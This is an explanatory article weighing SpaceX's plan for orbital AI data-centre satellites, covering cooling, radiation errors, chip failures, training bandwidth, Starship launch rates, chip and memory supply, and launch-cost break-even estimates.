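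SpaceX has relevant experience, with more than 10,000 Starlink satellites in orbit. Van Berkel checked the cooling of one model, assuming it had to shed 40 kilowatts at Musk's 370 kelvin. It should need about 19 square metres of two-sided radiator, but the radiators looked two to three times smaller in pictures. The most likely explanation is that the satellite handles less heat than he assumed, as Agüera y Arcas and colleagues' estimate of 28 kilowatts suggests. Van Berkel still finds it plausible to cool 100 kilowatts without pumps. SpaceX chose pumps for AI1, which make it easier to move heat across a large panel but add parts that can leak or wear out.

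SpaceX also promises on its website to cut the power used for cooling by a factor of ten. That's believable, since a satellite has no chillers or cooling towers, but the saving is smaller than it sounds. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report that American data centres use 9 to 40% more power than their computers do, for cooling and everything else, so removing all of that extra use would save the most efficient centres only 9% of what their computers use.

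### Would hotter chips halve the radiator?

Musk told the podcast hosts that if you raise the operating temperature by 20% in kelvin, "you can cut your radiator mass in half". The arithmetic is right, because radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, and 1.2 to the fourth power is 2.07. The same heat therefore needs slightly less than half the radiator area. The weight of the panels should fall about as much, though the pumps and pipes wouldn't shrink in proportion.

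The rule is hard to apply because today's AI chips slow down or shut off well below 408 kelvin (135°C), which is 20 percent above 340 kelvin. Hot transistors also leak more current, so the chip wastes more power and produces more heat. Heat shortens a chip's life too, which is worrying in a machine nobody can repair. Engineers often assume, as a crude estimate, that each extra 10°C roughly halves the life of electronics.

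Smaller increases in temperature still help. A radiator at 350 kelvin can be 11% smaller than one at 340, and one at 370 could be 29% smaller. Musk wants to design chips that run hotter, which might allow reductions of about this size, but the first satellites will use chips designed for the ground.

### Can neural networks tolerate radiation?

Musk said radiation mostly causes random bit flips, which turn a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. He said a few of these don't matter in a model with trillions of parameters, the numbers it learns in training.

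This is true of most bits. A parameter is often a 16-bit number, and flipping one of the lower bits changes it by about a percent. But some bits hold the exponent, which sets the number's size. In a common format, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.02 into about 7 × 10³⁶, and a number that large can ruin every answer until the satellite reloads the model. Flips can also occur in the ordinary program that runs the model, and Musk agreed that such programs are much more sensitive.

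Google has the best published measurements of how radiation affects AI chips. At a laboratory in California, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran AI software on a TPU, Google's AI chip, and its host computer while exposing them to a proton beam. They estimated that a chip in a dawn-dusk orbit, behind shielding equivalent to 10 millimetres of aluminium, would receive about 150 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year, or 750 rad over five years.

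The chip easily passed the test for lasting radiation damage. Its memory began to misbehave after 2,000 rad, almost three times the dose expected over five years, and everything else kept working up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose tested. The shielding isn't a big obstacle either. Aluminium 10 millimetres thick weighs 27 kilograms per square metre, so enclosing a one-metre cube would take about 160 kilograms.

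Temporary errors are a bigger nuisance. The chip produced a wrong result without warning about once every 17 rad, or nine times a year. Google calculates that a chip giving one answer a second would get roughly one in three million wrong this way, and calls that rate probably acceptable for inference. It surely is, since language models make mistakes far more often for other reasons. Memory errors that the chip detected but couldn't correct stopped the program about once every 44 rad, or three to four times a year.

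If GB300s are as sensitive to radiation as Google's chip, an AI1 with 72 of them would make nearly two silent errors a day and stop because of a memory error about twice every three days. An operator could tolerate this by restarting the affected chips. But Nvidia's chip is bigger and has more memory, so the real rates could be several times higher.

A large training run would have much more trouble. A gigawatt of AI1 satellites would hold about 600,000 chips. At Google's error rates, there would be a silent error among them every six seconds, and a memory error would stop a chip every 15 seconds. During training, the chips keep combining their results, so one bad number can spread to all of them, and one stopped chip can delay the rest. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say the effect on training needs more study. Musk's argument applies much better to a finished model with a few wrong bits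 than to training.

SpaceX seems to agree that ordinary chips aren't ideal. Its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said the first satellites would use Nvidia hardware and later ones would use radiation-hardened chips from Terafab, the chip factory SpaceX is planning, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026). Van Berkel thinks hardening makes no sense for AI, because hardened chips cost more and are years behind the best ordinary ones. Johnsen and Van Berkel may mean different things by hardening. A chip designer can add error checking to a modern chip at modest cost, and Google's results suggest that may be all SpaceX needs.

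Flights have so far tested very little of this. In late 2025 the startup Starcloud launched a small satellite with one Nvidia H100, a data centre chip two generations older than the GB300. The chip ran Google's Gemma language model and trained a tiny model on the works of Shakespeare. This showed that an ordinary GPU can survive a launch and do useful work in orbit. But an H100 draws at most 0.7 kilowatts, and AI1 will have to supply about 170 times as much power and get rid of the resulting heat. Nvidia has since announced a computing module for satellites, based on its Rubin chips.

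### What happens when a chip breaks?

When a chip fails on the ground, a technician replaces it. Musk said chip failures wouldn't be an issue in orbit, because most happen early. SpaceX would run the chips on the ground first, throw out the bad ones and launch the rest, which he called "quite reliable past a certain point".

Testing chips before launch is sensible, but it won't remove all the failures. The best public data come from Meta's 2024 report on 54 days of training Llama 3 with 16,384 H100 GPUs. Faults in the GPUs or their memory interrupted training 220 times, which is equivalent to about 9% of the chips failing in a year. If all those failures were permanent, a satellite losing chips at the same rate would have 62% of them left after five years, and an average of 80% over its five-year life.

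The actual losses should be smaller, because a restart fixes many of these faults and testing would catch some of the others. If 3% of the chips failed permanently each year, 86% would still work after five years, which would be a manageable loss. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest launching spare chips, which they call the easiest solution.

If a pump, a power converter or the joint that turns the solar array fails, the operator could lose all 72 chips at once, which is why AI1 has spare cooling loops. Losing one satellite hardly matters in a fleet of 8,300. SpaceX also knows a lot about which parts of a satellite wear out.

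In his statement on the xAI merger, Musk wrote that the satellites would have "no ongoing operational or maintenance needs". That's wrong about operations. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on experiments with two satellites from the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. On the first, heat and available energy limited how much computing the chips could do, whatever their rated speed. In another case, a model that answers questions about images had to stop when the hardware got too hot, and it would have lost its progress if the software hadn't been able to save and restore it.

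AI1 should have steadier sunlight and far better cooling than those satellites. But someone will still have to assign jobs to satellites, move work off hot or failing ones, and send up new models and software. Li and colleagues cut the transmission time for software updates by 57% on average by sending only what had changed.

### Why is training harder than inference?

Inference suits AI1 well because a whole model fits on board. The 72 GB300s in a rack have about 20 terabytes of fast memory between them. A model with a trillion parameters takes up one or two terabytes, which leaves room to serve many users at once. Questions and answers are mostly text, so they need little bandwidth.

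The delay isn't a problem either. Musk said the satellites would be about three milliseconds away, which is right when one is overhead, but in a dawn-dusk orbit they often won't be. At midday on the equator, the nearest ones are about 10,000 kilometres away, so the signal takes around 35 milliseconds each way. Someone waiting several seconds for a chatbot to answer wouldn't notice the difference.

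When a large model is trained, each group of chips usually processes different examples and calculates how the model's parameters should change. After every step, the groups average their changes so that they all start the next step with the same parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, this means exchanging terabytes of data at every step.

SpaceX expects each AI1 satellite to have about one terabit per second of laser links. In van Berkel's model of a data centre, each rack has 72 links of 0.8 terabits per second, or about 58 terabits per second in total, and can send data to any other rack at close to full speed. Satellites would mostly send data to their neighbours, which would pass it along.

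Van Berkel compared a one-gigawatt data centre of 8,000 racks with a grid of 8,000 satellites. He looked at how much data could pass from one half of each network to the other per second, because the averaging requires the halves to exchange data. He assumed the satellites had 0.1-terabit lasers, like those on today's Starlinks.

| Network | Data crossing the middle each second | Delay across the network |
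|---|---|---|
| Data centre on the ground | 28,800 terabytes | 4 microseconds |
| Satellites in a flat grid | 2.25 terabytes | 1,800 microseconds |
| Satellites in a cube | 10 terabytes | 600 microseconds |

With so little bandwidth, the chips would be idle nearly all the time. Van Berkel estimates that training would run a hundred to a thousand times slower than on the ground. He calls it "not credible" that training the largest models in orbit will be cost-effective in two to three years, and thinks even ten years is optimistic.

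His model is crude, as he says, and better lasers would change the result a lot. By his method, the cube would be about 400 times slower than a system on the ground. It would be about 40 times slower if every link carried a terabit per second, and about four times slower with 10 terabits per second. He expects the real slowdown to be worse, because data would cross the middle of the cube more than once and the longer delays would add up.

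Google's Suncatcher project aims to send ten terabits a second between satellites. A laser beam spreads out as it travels, so a receiver twice as far away catches a quarter of the light. Starlink satellites can be up to 5,400 kilometres apart, and at long range a receiver gets about a millionth of a watt. The fast optical equipment used in data centres needs hundreds of times more power than that. Google would therefore fly its satellites close together. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe a cluster of 81 within a circle two kilometres across, with neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart. They have sent 0.8 terabits a second each way between two devices on a laboratory bench.

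Flying satellites that close together is less dangerous than it sounds, because each one follows its own natural orbit and the orbits fit together. The cluster changes shape twice per lap and returns to its starting arrangement, and the satellites need only a little fuel to correct for the Earth's bulge and other disturbances. The cluster's small scale is a bigger weakness than its tight spacing. If each of the 81 satellites were as powerful as AI1, the whole cluster would use about 10 megawatts, a hundredth of what the largest data centres draw.

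Another option is to build bigger satellites. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a long row of panels that each combine solar cells, chips and a radiator. Copper cables would carry 0.8 terabits a second over the half metre between neighbouring panels, which avoids the need to aim lasers. This would suit models slightly too large for one rack. But a satellite big enough to train the largest models wouldn't fit on any rocket, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out that robots or astronauts would have to assemble it in orbit. It would also have trouble dodging debris.

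In an interview with Michigan Public (2026), Rebekah Reed, a former NASA official now at Harvard, describes the same choice between very large satellites and very large constellations.

Van Berkel may be too pessimistic about software. He says there is no obvious alternative to averaging after every step, but Google DeepMind published one in 2023, called DiLoCo. Each group of chips trains by itself for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results. In tests with eight groups, it worked about as well as the usual method with 500 times less communication, which would more than make up for a 400-fold slowdown. It probably wouldn't work as well with 8,000 groups, because the copies of the model drift apart between averages, but it might work with a few dozen Suncatcher-sized clusters.

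SpaceX may not need any of this at first. If Musk is right that most AI computing will be inference, the company could leave large training runs to data centres on the ground.

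## Could enough satellites and chips be made and launched?

Enough satellites and chips probably could not be made and launched by Musk's dates. By an estimate that Musk accepted on the podcast, SpaceX would have to fly Starship about 10,000 times a year to launch 100 gigawatts of AI annually. The rocket had flown four times in 2026 by early December. Making enough chips would be nearly as hard. The processors for 100 gigawatts would take about two fifths of the world's most advanced chipmaking capacity, and their memory would take even more factory space. The satellites and solar cells look easier to make.

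These volumes matter mainly for the five-year claim, which needs a few hundred gigawatts a year by early 2031. They matter much less for the 36-month claim, because orbit could become the cheapest place for AI while it still has few satellites.

### How many flights would 100 gigawatts take?

At Musk's 100 kilowatts per ton, 100 gigawatts of satellites weigh a million tons. At AI1's 70, they weigh 1.43 million.

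Starship hasn't carried its full load yet either. Scientific American gives its capacity as 100 metric tons, but its heaviest cargo so far was about 44 tons. The table shows how many flights a year it would take to launch 100 gigawatts.

| Cargo per flight | At Musk's 100 kW per ton | At AI1's 70 kW per ton |
|---|---|---|
| 44 tons, the most so far | 22,700 | 32,500 |
| 100 tons, the stated capacity | 10,000 | 14,300 |
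| 200 tons, from Musk's merger statement | 5,000 | 7,100 |

With Starship's current cargo capacity and AI1's power per ton, SpaceX would have to launch every 16 minutes. It could need to launch even more often, because the best orbit for AI satellites, the dawn-dusk orbit, runs roughly north to south. A rocket heading that way gets no push from the Earth's rotation, which would reduce Starship's cargo by perhaps 20 to 30 tons. Musk said on Cheeky Pint that the orbit doesn't have to be polar, but in most other low orbits the satellites need heavy batteries or have to pause in the Earth's shadow.

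Musk thought 20 or 30 ships might be enough for 10,000 flights a year. He assumed that each ship would fly once every 30 hours, because a ship can return only when the Earth's rotation has brought the launch site back under its path. At that rate each ship would make 292 flights a year, so SpaceX would need about 34 ships, close to his estimate.

The 30-hour figure is much more doubtful. Starship's November flight lasted about 22.5 hours, which would leave crews 7.5 hours to inspect the ship, load new satellites, stack it on a booster and refuel it. The ship's heat shield has more than 18,000 ceramic tiles, according to Payload's *Starship Sticks the Water Landing on Flight 13*. The Space Shuttle also had a tiled heat shield, and NASA never flew the same shuttle twice in less than 54 days. SpaceX's record for reusing a Falcon 9 booster, which never reaches orbital speed, is about nine days.

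SpaceX could make up for slower turnarounds by building more ships. It would need about 270 if each flew every ten days. That's a lot, but not an absurd number for a company that wants to mass-produce them.

### Where does Starship stand?

Starship consists of a booster called Super Heavy and an upper stage, usually called the ship, which carries cargo to orbit. SpaceX wants to reuse both. A launch tower with two giant arms is supposed to catch each one as it comes back, so that it can fly again soon.

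SpaceX has launched Starship 15 times since April 2023. The four flights in 2026 all used its third version.

| Flight | Date | Cargo | Booster | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22 May | 37.5 tons, not to orbit | Hit the water at high speed | Soft splashdown |
| 13 | 24 July | 34 tons, not to orbit | Hit the water at high speed | Soft splashdown |
| 14 | 28 September | 44 tons, to orbit | Controlled splashdown | Controlled splashdown |
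| 15 | 13 November | 44 tons, to orbit | Controlled splashdown | The tower caught it |

Starship has progressed quickly. Payload reports that in July, only 5 of the 13 engines fired for the booster's landing burn. Four months later, SpaceX put 26 working Starlink satellites into orbit and caught the returning ship with the tower. Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026) notes that the tower had never caught a ship before.

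SpaceX had hoped to catch the booster on the same flight, but *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake* (Boyle, 2026) reports that the company called off the catch and sent the booster to splash down offshore. According to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Catches Starship as Flight 15 Booster Diverts Offshore* (2026), SpaceX said the booster had ended its return burn early because it was low on fuel. Low fuel is slightly worrying on a flight with less than half of the planned cargo, though a fault could explain it as well as a lack of margin could.

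According to *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test* (Dinner, 2026), the tower has caught three boosters, all on earlier flights, and SpaceX has flown two of them again. It hasn't yet recovered a booster of the current version, and no ship has flown twice. The 10,000 flights depend on SpaceX routinely recovering boosters and reusing ships. If it threw away the ship after each flight, it would have to build more than one an hour.

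The next Starship flight is due on 16 December at the earliest. Lausson (2026), in *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours*, points out that this would be only 33 days after the last one, the shortest gap yet between Starship flights. At that rate, SpaceX would launch 11 flights a year.

SpaceX increased launches of its established Falcon rockets from 61 in 2022 to 96 in 2023 and 165 in 2025, or about 40% a year. To get from five Starship flights in 2026 to 10,000 in 2030, it would have to increase its launch rate almost sevenfold each year. A million tons a year would be more than 800 times the mass that Falcon rockets lifted in 2023, which was about 1,200 tons.

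Starship's launch rate could still grow faster than Falcon 9's did. SpaceX has to build a new upper stage for every Falcon 9 launch, but it wouldn't have to for a fully reusable Starship. Starlink also gives SpaceX a reason to fly Starship often that doesn't depend on AI. According to Dinner, the 26 Starlinks on the November flight add as much data capacity as ten Falcon 9 launches.

If flights tripled every year from five in 2026, SpaceX would make about 1,200 in 2031. If each flight carried 100 tons of satellites with AI1's power per ton, SpaceX would launch about 8.5 gigawatts a year. Even such remarkable growth would leave it far below the few hundred gigawatts that Musk expects.

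SpaceX's past forecasts for Starship don't suggest it will beat this. In November 2024, the manager of its Texas launch site hoped for up to 25 launches in 2025 and a ship catch within six months. SpaceX made five launches in 2025, and the catch took two years.

### Would launch sites, licences or fuel run out?

When Patel asked how a city could live with a launch every hour, Musk replied that airlines fly more often. He's right about the numbers, since US air traffic controllers handle more than 40,000 flights a day and SpaceX would add 27. But Patel pointed out that airlines have a lot of airports. A rocket also closes a large area of sky and sea, and it's loud enough to rattle windows miles away, both at launch and on return.

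If each launch pad handled one flight a day, SpaceX would need about 27 pads for 10,000 flights a year. All four of this year's flights used the same pad in South Texas. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses US launches, raised the limit there from 5 to 25 flights a year in 2025. SpaceX's plans for two sites in Florida covered up to 44 and 76 flights a year. The Texas limit and the Florida plans add up to 145 flights a year, less than 2% of the 10,000 Musk has in mind. The Florida sites would be especially useful for AI satellites because rockets can fly south over the sea from there. Lausson reports that a booster is already on its way to Florida.

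SpaceX would also outgrow its satellite licence. The FCC has allowed up to a million Starmind satellites, and operators sometimes ask for more than they intend to launch (Hu, 2026, *SpaceX获首张“太空数据中心许可证”*). But launching 100 gigawatts a year would take about 833,000 satellites the size of AI1 each year, so SpaceX would use up the licence in 15 months. It would need much bigger satellites or permission for several million.

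If the satellites last five years, about a million tons of them would also burn up in the atmosphere every year. That's probably at least ten times the mass of the meteoroids that burn up, and nobody knows much about the effects. Regulators could reasonably object to this well before SpaceX reached 10,000 flights.

Fuel is a less immediate limit. A full Starship holds about 5,200 tons of propellant, roughly 1,100 tons of it liquid methane and the rest liquid oxygen. Ten thousand flights a year would burn 11 million tons of methane, about 1.5% of US natural gas production. Making the oxygen would take a little over 2 gigawatts of electricity around the clock. SpaceX would need pipelines and its own oxygen plants, since each flight uses about 260 truckloads of propellant.

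Musk said rockets could launch about a terawatt of AI a year from Earth before fuel supply became a problem. By his figures, that would take 100,000 flights and 15% of US natural gas production, so his limit is reasonable. With today's cargo per flight and AI1's power per ton, it would take almost half.

Using methane to launch the satellites isn't wasteful if they work. Efficient power plants could turn the methane from 10,000 flights into about 10 gigawatts of electricity for one year. The satellites launched on those flights would run 100 gigawatts of computing for about five years, which is 50 times as much energy.

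### Can SpaceX make the satellites and their solar panels?

Making 833,000 satellites a year means finishing one every 38 seconds. SpaceX has far more practice than any other satellite maker, but it has only about 11,000 Starlinks in orbit after seven years of launches.

Cars are a more encouraging comparison. An AI1 satellite should weigh about two tons, roughly as much as a Tesla, and Tesla made about 1.65 million cars in 2025, twice the number of satellites needed each year. A satellite is harder to make than a car and has to work without repairs, but the number needed isn't by itself a good reason to dismiss the plan.

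Each AI1 has 600 square metres of solar panels, so a year's satellites would carry 500 square kilometres of them. Manufacturers would rate these panels at about 92 gigawatts, based on sunlight at ground level, which is weaker than in orbit. Musk's aim of making 100 gigawatts of solar cells a year would therefore provide enough for 100 gigawatts of satellites, with little left over for data centres on the ground.

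Solar is the most believable of Musk's production targets. The world installed more than 600 gigawatts of solar panels in 2025, nearly all from Chinese companies, which have often taken less than two years to open factories making tens of gigawatts a year. Musk says SpaceX and Tesla intend to do every step themselves, from raw materials to finished cells. That takes longer, especially refining silicon, but they could buy silicon or wafers from others at first.

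But at the start of 2026, American factories could make only a few gigawatts of silicon cells a year. Most US solar factories assemble panels from imported cells. Musk said in August that his planned cell factories were under construction, so his date of about January 2029 is still possible. Even if they open a year or two late, Starship will probably be the tighter limit.

### How many chips would it take?

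Musk based his chip calculation on the largest piece of silicon that a chipmaking machine can print at a time by projecting a stencil, called a reticle, onto it. That piece is at most about 26 by 33 millimetres. He assumed that each full-size piece uses a kilowatt, so 100 gigawatts needs 100 million of them. His assumption is close to the power use of current chips, since a GB300 has two such pieces and uses about 1.9 kilowatts, including its share of the rack's power use.

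Factories make these pieces on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon 300 millimetres across. The number of wafers follows roughly like this:

1. About 60 full-size pieces fit on a wafer.
2. Some of them have defects. If two thirds work, a wafer gives 40 good ones.
3. At 40 per wafer, 100 million pieces take 2.5 million wafers a year, or about 210,000 a month.

Patel suggested that the plan would need "millions of wafers a month", and Musk agreed that it could be "north of a million". This is about five times what the processors alone would need, but Musk added that the factory has to make memory too, which increases the number of wafers needed.

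A GB300 has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, made of 96 thin memory chips in stacks. A wafer might yield about 325 good chips, so each GB300 uses about three tenths of a memory wafer. The 50 million GB300s in 100 gigawatts would therefore need about 1.2 million memory wafers a month, six times as many wafers as the processors need.

Musk said on Cheeky Pint that memory was his biggest concern, because he saw a clearer path to enough processors. These numbers support him. The world's DRAM factories, which make the type of memory used in AI chips and ordinary computers, can process about two million wafers a month. The satellites would take well over half of that capacity, and data centres, phones and laptops already compete for it.

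For processors, industry estimates suggest that TSMC of Taiwan, the largest maker of advanced chips, can process very roughly 400,000 wafers a month on its three newest generations of technology. Samsung and Intel add perhaps 100,000. The 210,000 needed for Musk's satellites would be about two fifths of that total.

More factories would need more of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each machine can handle perhaps 3,000 advanced wafers a month, because every wafer passes through about 20 times. Musk's processors would need about 70 of these machines, while ASML ships around 50 a year to all its customers. ASML could expand, but Musk would have to persuade it to, or outbid TSMC for the machines. When asked whether he would make such machines himself, he said he didn't know yet.

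Musk says he has urged TSMC, Samsung and the memory maker Micron to build faster, and has offered to guarantee that he would buy the new factories' output. They are expanding, but he acknowledged that memory makers have good reason to be careful after going through "boom and bust 10 times". A guarantee from one customer would help, but a factory built to last for decades also needs buyers after the contract ends.

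### How far has Terafab got?

Musk's answer to the shortage is Terafab, a chip factory for SpaceX and Tesla. In February, he said he didn't yet know how to build a chip factory and that "we could just flounder in failure". He planned to start with a small one and make his mistakes there.

In March, Musk said the project would begin with an "advanced technology fab" in Austin that could make and test any kind of chip, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI Chip Project to Kick Off in Texas* (2026). That sounds like the small factory. Fortune (2026) reports that he wanted Terafab to make enough chips each year for 100 to 200 gigawatts of computing on Earth and a terawatt in space, but gave no dates.

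The large factory will be in Grimes County, northwest of Houston. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026) describes a first phase costing more than $16.8 billion and creating 3,000 jobs, with a state grant of $30 million. SpaceX plans to make processors and memory and package them together on the same site. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* explains that companies usually do these jobs in separate factories.

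Tom's Hardware also expects the first phase to use Intel's 14A manufacturing process. This makes the plan considerably more plausible than it was in February, because working out how to make such small transistors reliably takes years and Intel has already done much of that work. Staff at Terafab would still have to get the process running well in a new building.

It isn't clear how much of Terafab has been built. Jin reported in August that construction had begun (*Началось строительство гигантского Terafab*, 2026), but Frank still called the factory "proposed" in October (*SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory*, 2026). Alex gives 2027 as the target for test chips (*Tesla and SpaceX Terafab*, 2026). Test chips show that a process works, but they can come years before large-scale production.

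Musk says even TSMC and Samsung need five years to bring a new factory to full production. At that pace, a factory started in August 2026 would reach full production in August 2031. That is after the deadline for his five-year claim, and well after 2030, when he wanted to have chips for 100 gigawatts. Terafab would have to be more than a year faster than TSMC and Samsung to be of much use for either goal.

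The first phase is also small compared with the ambition. A common estimate is that a factory at about this level of technology costs $28 billion for a capacity of 50,000 wafers a month. At that price, the first phase's $16.8 billion would buy capacity for 30,000 wafers a month, enough to make processors for about 14 gigawatts a year. Forkast puts the possible total investment at $119 billion, which would buy capacity for about 210,000 wafers a month. That is roughly what 100 gigawatts a year would take, but it would leave no money for memory.

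SpaceX and Tesla aim for much more than that. Electrek (2026) quotes Tesla's goal of "producing over 1 terawatt of compute per year". According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Musk has said Terafab will start at 100,000 wafers a month and grow to a million, about 70% of TSMC's current output of all kinds of chips. But even a million wafers a month would provide just under half a terawatt a year if they all held processors, and only about 70 gigawatts a year if the factory also made all the memory.

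The two targets are incompatible unless the chips change a lot. New chips use more power for their size, so each gigawatt requires fewer wafers, and a satellite used for simple queries might need less memory than a GB300. But these changes seem unlikely to close such a large gap within a few years.

SpaceX will have to buy most of its chips from other companies until at least 2030. It told investors in October that it was confident of adding 10 gigawatts of computing in 2027, according to JRJ's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That would be a tenth of Musk's yearly target for orbit, and nearly all of it will be on the ground because no AI1 is due to fly before late 2027.

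### Why does Musk want a factory on the Moon?

Musk plans to grow beyond a terawatt a year by making solar cells and radiators on the Moon, where the soil is about 20% silicon and contains plenty of aluminium. Most of the weight would then not have to be launched from Earth. The chips are light enough to send from Earth, at least at first.

A mass driver, a long track that uses magnets instead of rocket fuel to speed up its cargo, would then launch the satellites. Musk wants it to reach 2.5 kilometres per second, slightly more than the 2.4 needed to escape the Moon's gravity. The Moon has no air to slow the satellites down or burn them up. If they accelerated at 100 times Earth's gravity, the track would be only about three kilometres long, but a satellite with folding solar panels might need gentler acceleration and therefore a longer track.

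Musk thinks the mass driver could launch a petawatt (a thousand terawatts) of AI a year, which would weigh 10 billion tons at 100 kilowatts per ton. The mass driver alone would use about a terawatt of electricity, twice what the United States uses on average. That's a thousandth of the power that each year's launched AI would run on, so the idea makes sense in terms of energy.

Building the factory is the hard part. SpaceX plans to land an uncrewed Starship on the Moon in late 2027, and refuelling it in orbit for the trip will take an estimated 6 to 22 other flights. If a lunar factory weighed 100,000 tons and each landing delivered 100 tons, SpaceX would need 1,000 landings, or 7,000 to 23,000 Starship flights including refuelling. SpaceX would have to come close to Musk's launch rate from Earth before the factory could start replacing those launches.

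## Would computing in orbit be cheaper by 2029?

Computing in orbit probably won't be cheaper by 2029. To match the cost of a data centre on the ground, SpaceX would have to launch satellites for around $100 per kilogram, when customers now pay $1,500 or more. It would also have to build them for much less than Starlink satellites seem to cost. In the most optimistic detailed study, orbit matches the ground on cost between 2029 and 2031, just after Musk's deadline of February 2029. Other estimates are for the mid-2030s or later.

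Musk's better argument for orbit is that it could save time. At current rental prices, leaving a chip idle for one year costs its owner at least five times as much as running it on grid electricity for five years. An AI company could therefore sensibly pay extra for orbit if that got its chips running sooner, but the same money would also buy quicker access to power on Earth.

### How much could free electricity save?

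By Patel's figure, free electricity would save at most 10 to 15% of the cost of a data centre, which may be a little high. Van Berkel estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $35 billion to $60 billion to build and about $0.9 billion a year to run, including $0.6 billion for energy. Energy would then be 5 to 8% of the total cost over five years. The share is 8 to 10% in Forethought's cost model, which spreads the cost of the building over 20 years instead of charging it all to the first five.

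Musk's reply, that solar power is ten times cheaper in orbit, is about right for the equipment alone. Supplying a steady gigawatt on the ground takes about 4.1 GW of panels and 16 GWh of batteries, which cost roughly $7.7 billion at the prices used earlier. In orbit it takes less than 0.8 GW of panels and almost no batteries. If a watt of panels cost the same in both places, the orbital equipment would cost about $0.84 billion, or nine times cheaper.

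However, the panels on the ground last 25 years and the batteries about 13, while a satellite lasts about five. Excluding launch costs, the ninefold advantage falls to about two and a half times per year of use, or nearly four times with interest at 7%.

Most data centres buy power from the grid, often for around 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, rather than running on solar panels and batteries. An orbital data centre has to beat that price wherever the grid has spare capacity. Starcloud, the startup that put an Nvidia H100 in orbit, is aiming for about 5 cents with its next satellite, according to The Next Web. Even if it succeeds, saving 2 cents would cut a data centre's total cost by only 2 or 3%.

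### What would launches have to cost?

The simplest test is to compare the cost of launching a kilowatt of computing with the cost of the electricity it would have used on the ground:

1. Five years is 43,800 hours, so one kilowatt uses 43,800 kilowatt-hours.
2. At 7 cents each, that electricity costs about $3,070.
3. At Musk's 100 kilowatts per ton, each kilowatt of computing needs 10 kilograms of satellite.
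4. Launching 10 kilograms uses up the whole $3,070 at a price of $307 per kilogram.

SpaceX would then have saved nothing on electricity and would still have to pay for the satellite. Ground data centres also need extra power for cooling, which could raise the break-even price to about $430 at most.

Heavier satellites make the test much harder to pass. In *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, estimates that a satellite would weigh 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt, including about 17 for solar panels and 12 or 13 for radiators. SpaceX's figure for AI1 works out to only 14 kilograms per kilowatt, mainly because SpaceX assumes lighter panels and radiators.

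A shorter operating life also weakens the case for orbit, because it reduces the total savings on electricity. Tomaswick (2026), in *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?*, reports that a later paper by Turyshev assumes operators replace their computers every four years. The table applies both changes.

| Satellite | Mass per kilowatt | Break-even launch price, five years | Break-even launch price, four years | Launch cost per kilowatt at $1,500 per kg |
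|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's assumption | 10 kg | $307 per kg | $245 per kg | $15,000 |
| AI1 | 14.3 kg | $215 per kg | $172 per kg | $21,400 |
| Recent Starlink | 20.5 kg | $150 per kg | $120 per kg | $30,800 |
| Turyshev's typical case | 40 kg | $77 per kg | $61 per kg | $60,000 |

Today's launch prices are far too high to pass this test. A Falcon 9 flight lists at about $74 million, according to Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure*, and Turyshev's comparison implies about $3,400 per kilogram. Forethought uses a present cost of $1,500 per kilogram. At that lower price, launching even Musk's very light satellite costs five times as much as the electricity it saves.

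SpaceX would pay its own costs rather than the list price. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite estimates that its profit margin is as high as 75%, which would put its cost on a Falcon 9 at about $850 per kilogram. That is still almost three times the break-even price for the lightest satellite in the table, so the plan depends on Starship.

The worst case is a heavy satellite that operators throw away when its chips become outdated. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) estimates that replacing whole satellites would take 10 to 15 tons of new hardware per megawatt every year, or 10 to 15 kilograms per kilowatt. A year's electricity for one kilowatt costs about $610, so launches would have to cost only $41 to $61 per kilogram to break even.

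### How cheap could Starship make them?

Starship's cost per kilogram depends on how often SpaceX can reuse each rocket and how much each flight carries. Forethought assumes a complete Starship costs $90 million to build, and adds the cost of operating and refurbishing it. The table shows Forethought's results for loads of 150 to 200 tons. It also shows the cost per kilogram if the same flights carried 100 tons, Starship's stated capacity, or 44 tons, the most it has carried so far.

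| Reuse | Cost per flight | Forethought's loads | 100 tons | 44 tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $95 million | $475 per kg | $950 per kg | $2,160 per kg |
| Booster flies 10 times, ship once | $41 million | $228 per kg | $410 per kg | $930 per kg |
| Both fly 10 times | $14 million | $93 per kg | $140 per kg | $320 per kg |
| Both fly 25 times | $7.6 million | $51 per kg | $76 per kg | $170 per kg |

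SpaceX's public target is $100 per kilogram, according to Space Insider. To get close, SpaceX has to fly each ship about ten times with a full load, and no ship has yet flown twice. Even with Forethought's larger loads, reusing only the booster wouldn't be enough for AI1 to break even on electricity.

Once SpaceX can reuse both parts, though, costs should fall quickly. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that using each part ten times would lower SpaceX's own cost to $60 per kilogram or less, and that using each a hundred times would lower it to about $15. Forethought estimates a minimum of about $13, most of it for fuel and ground crews.

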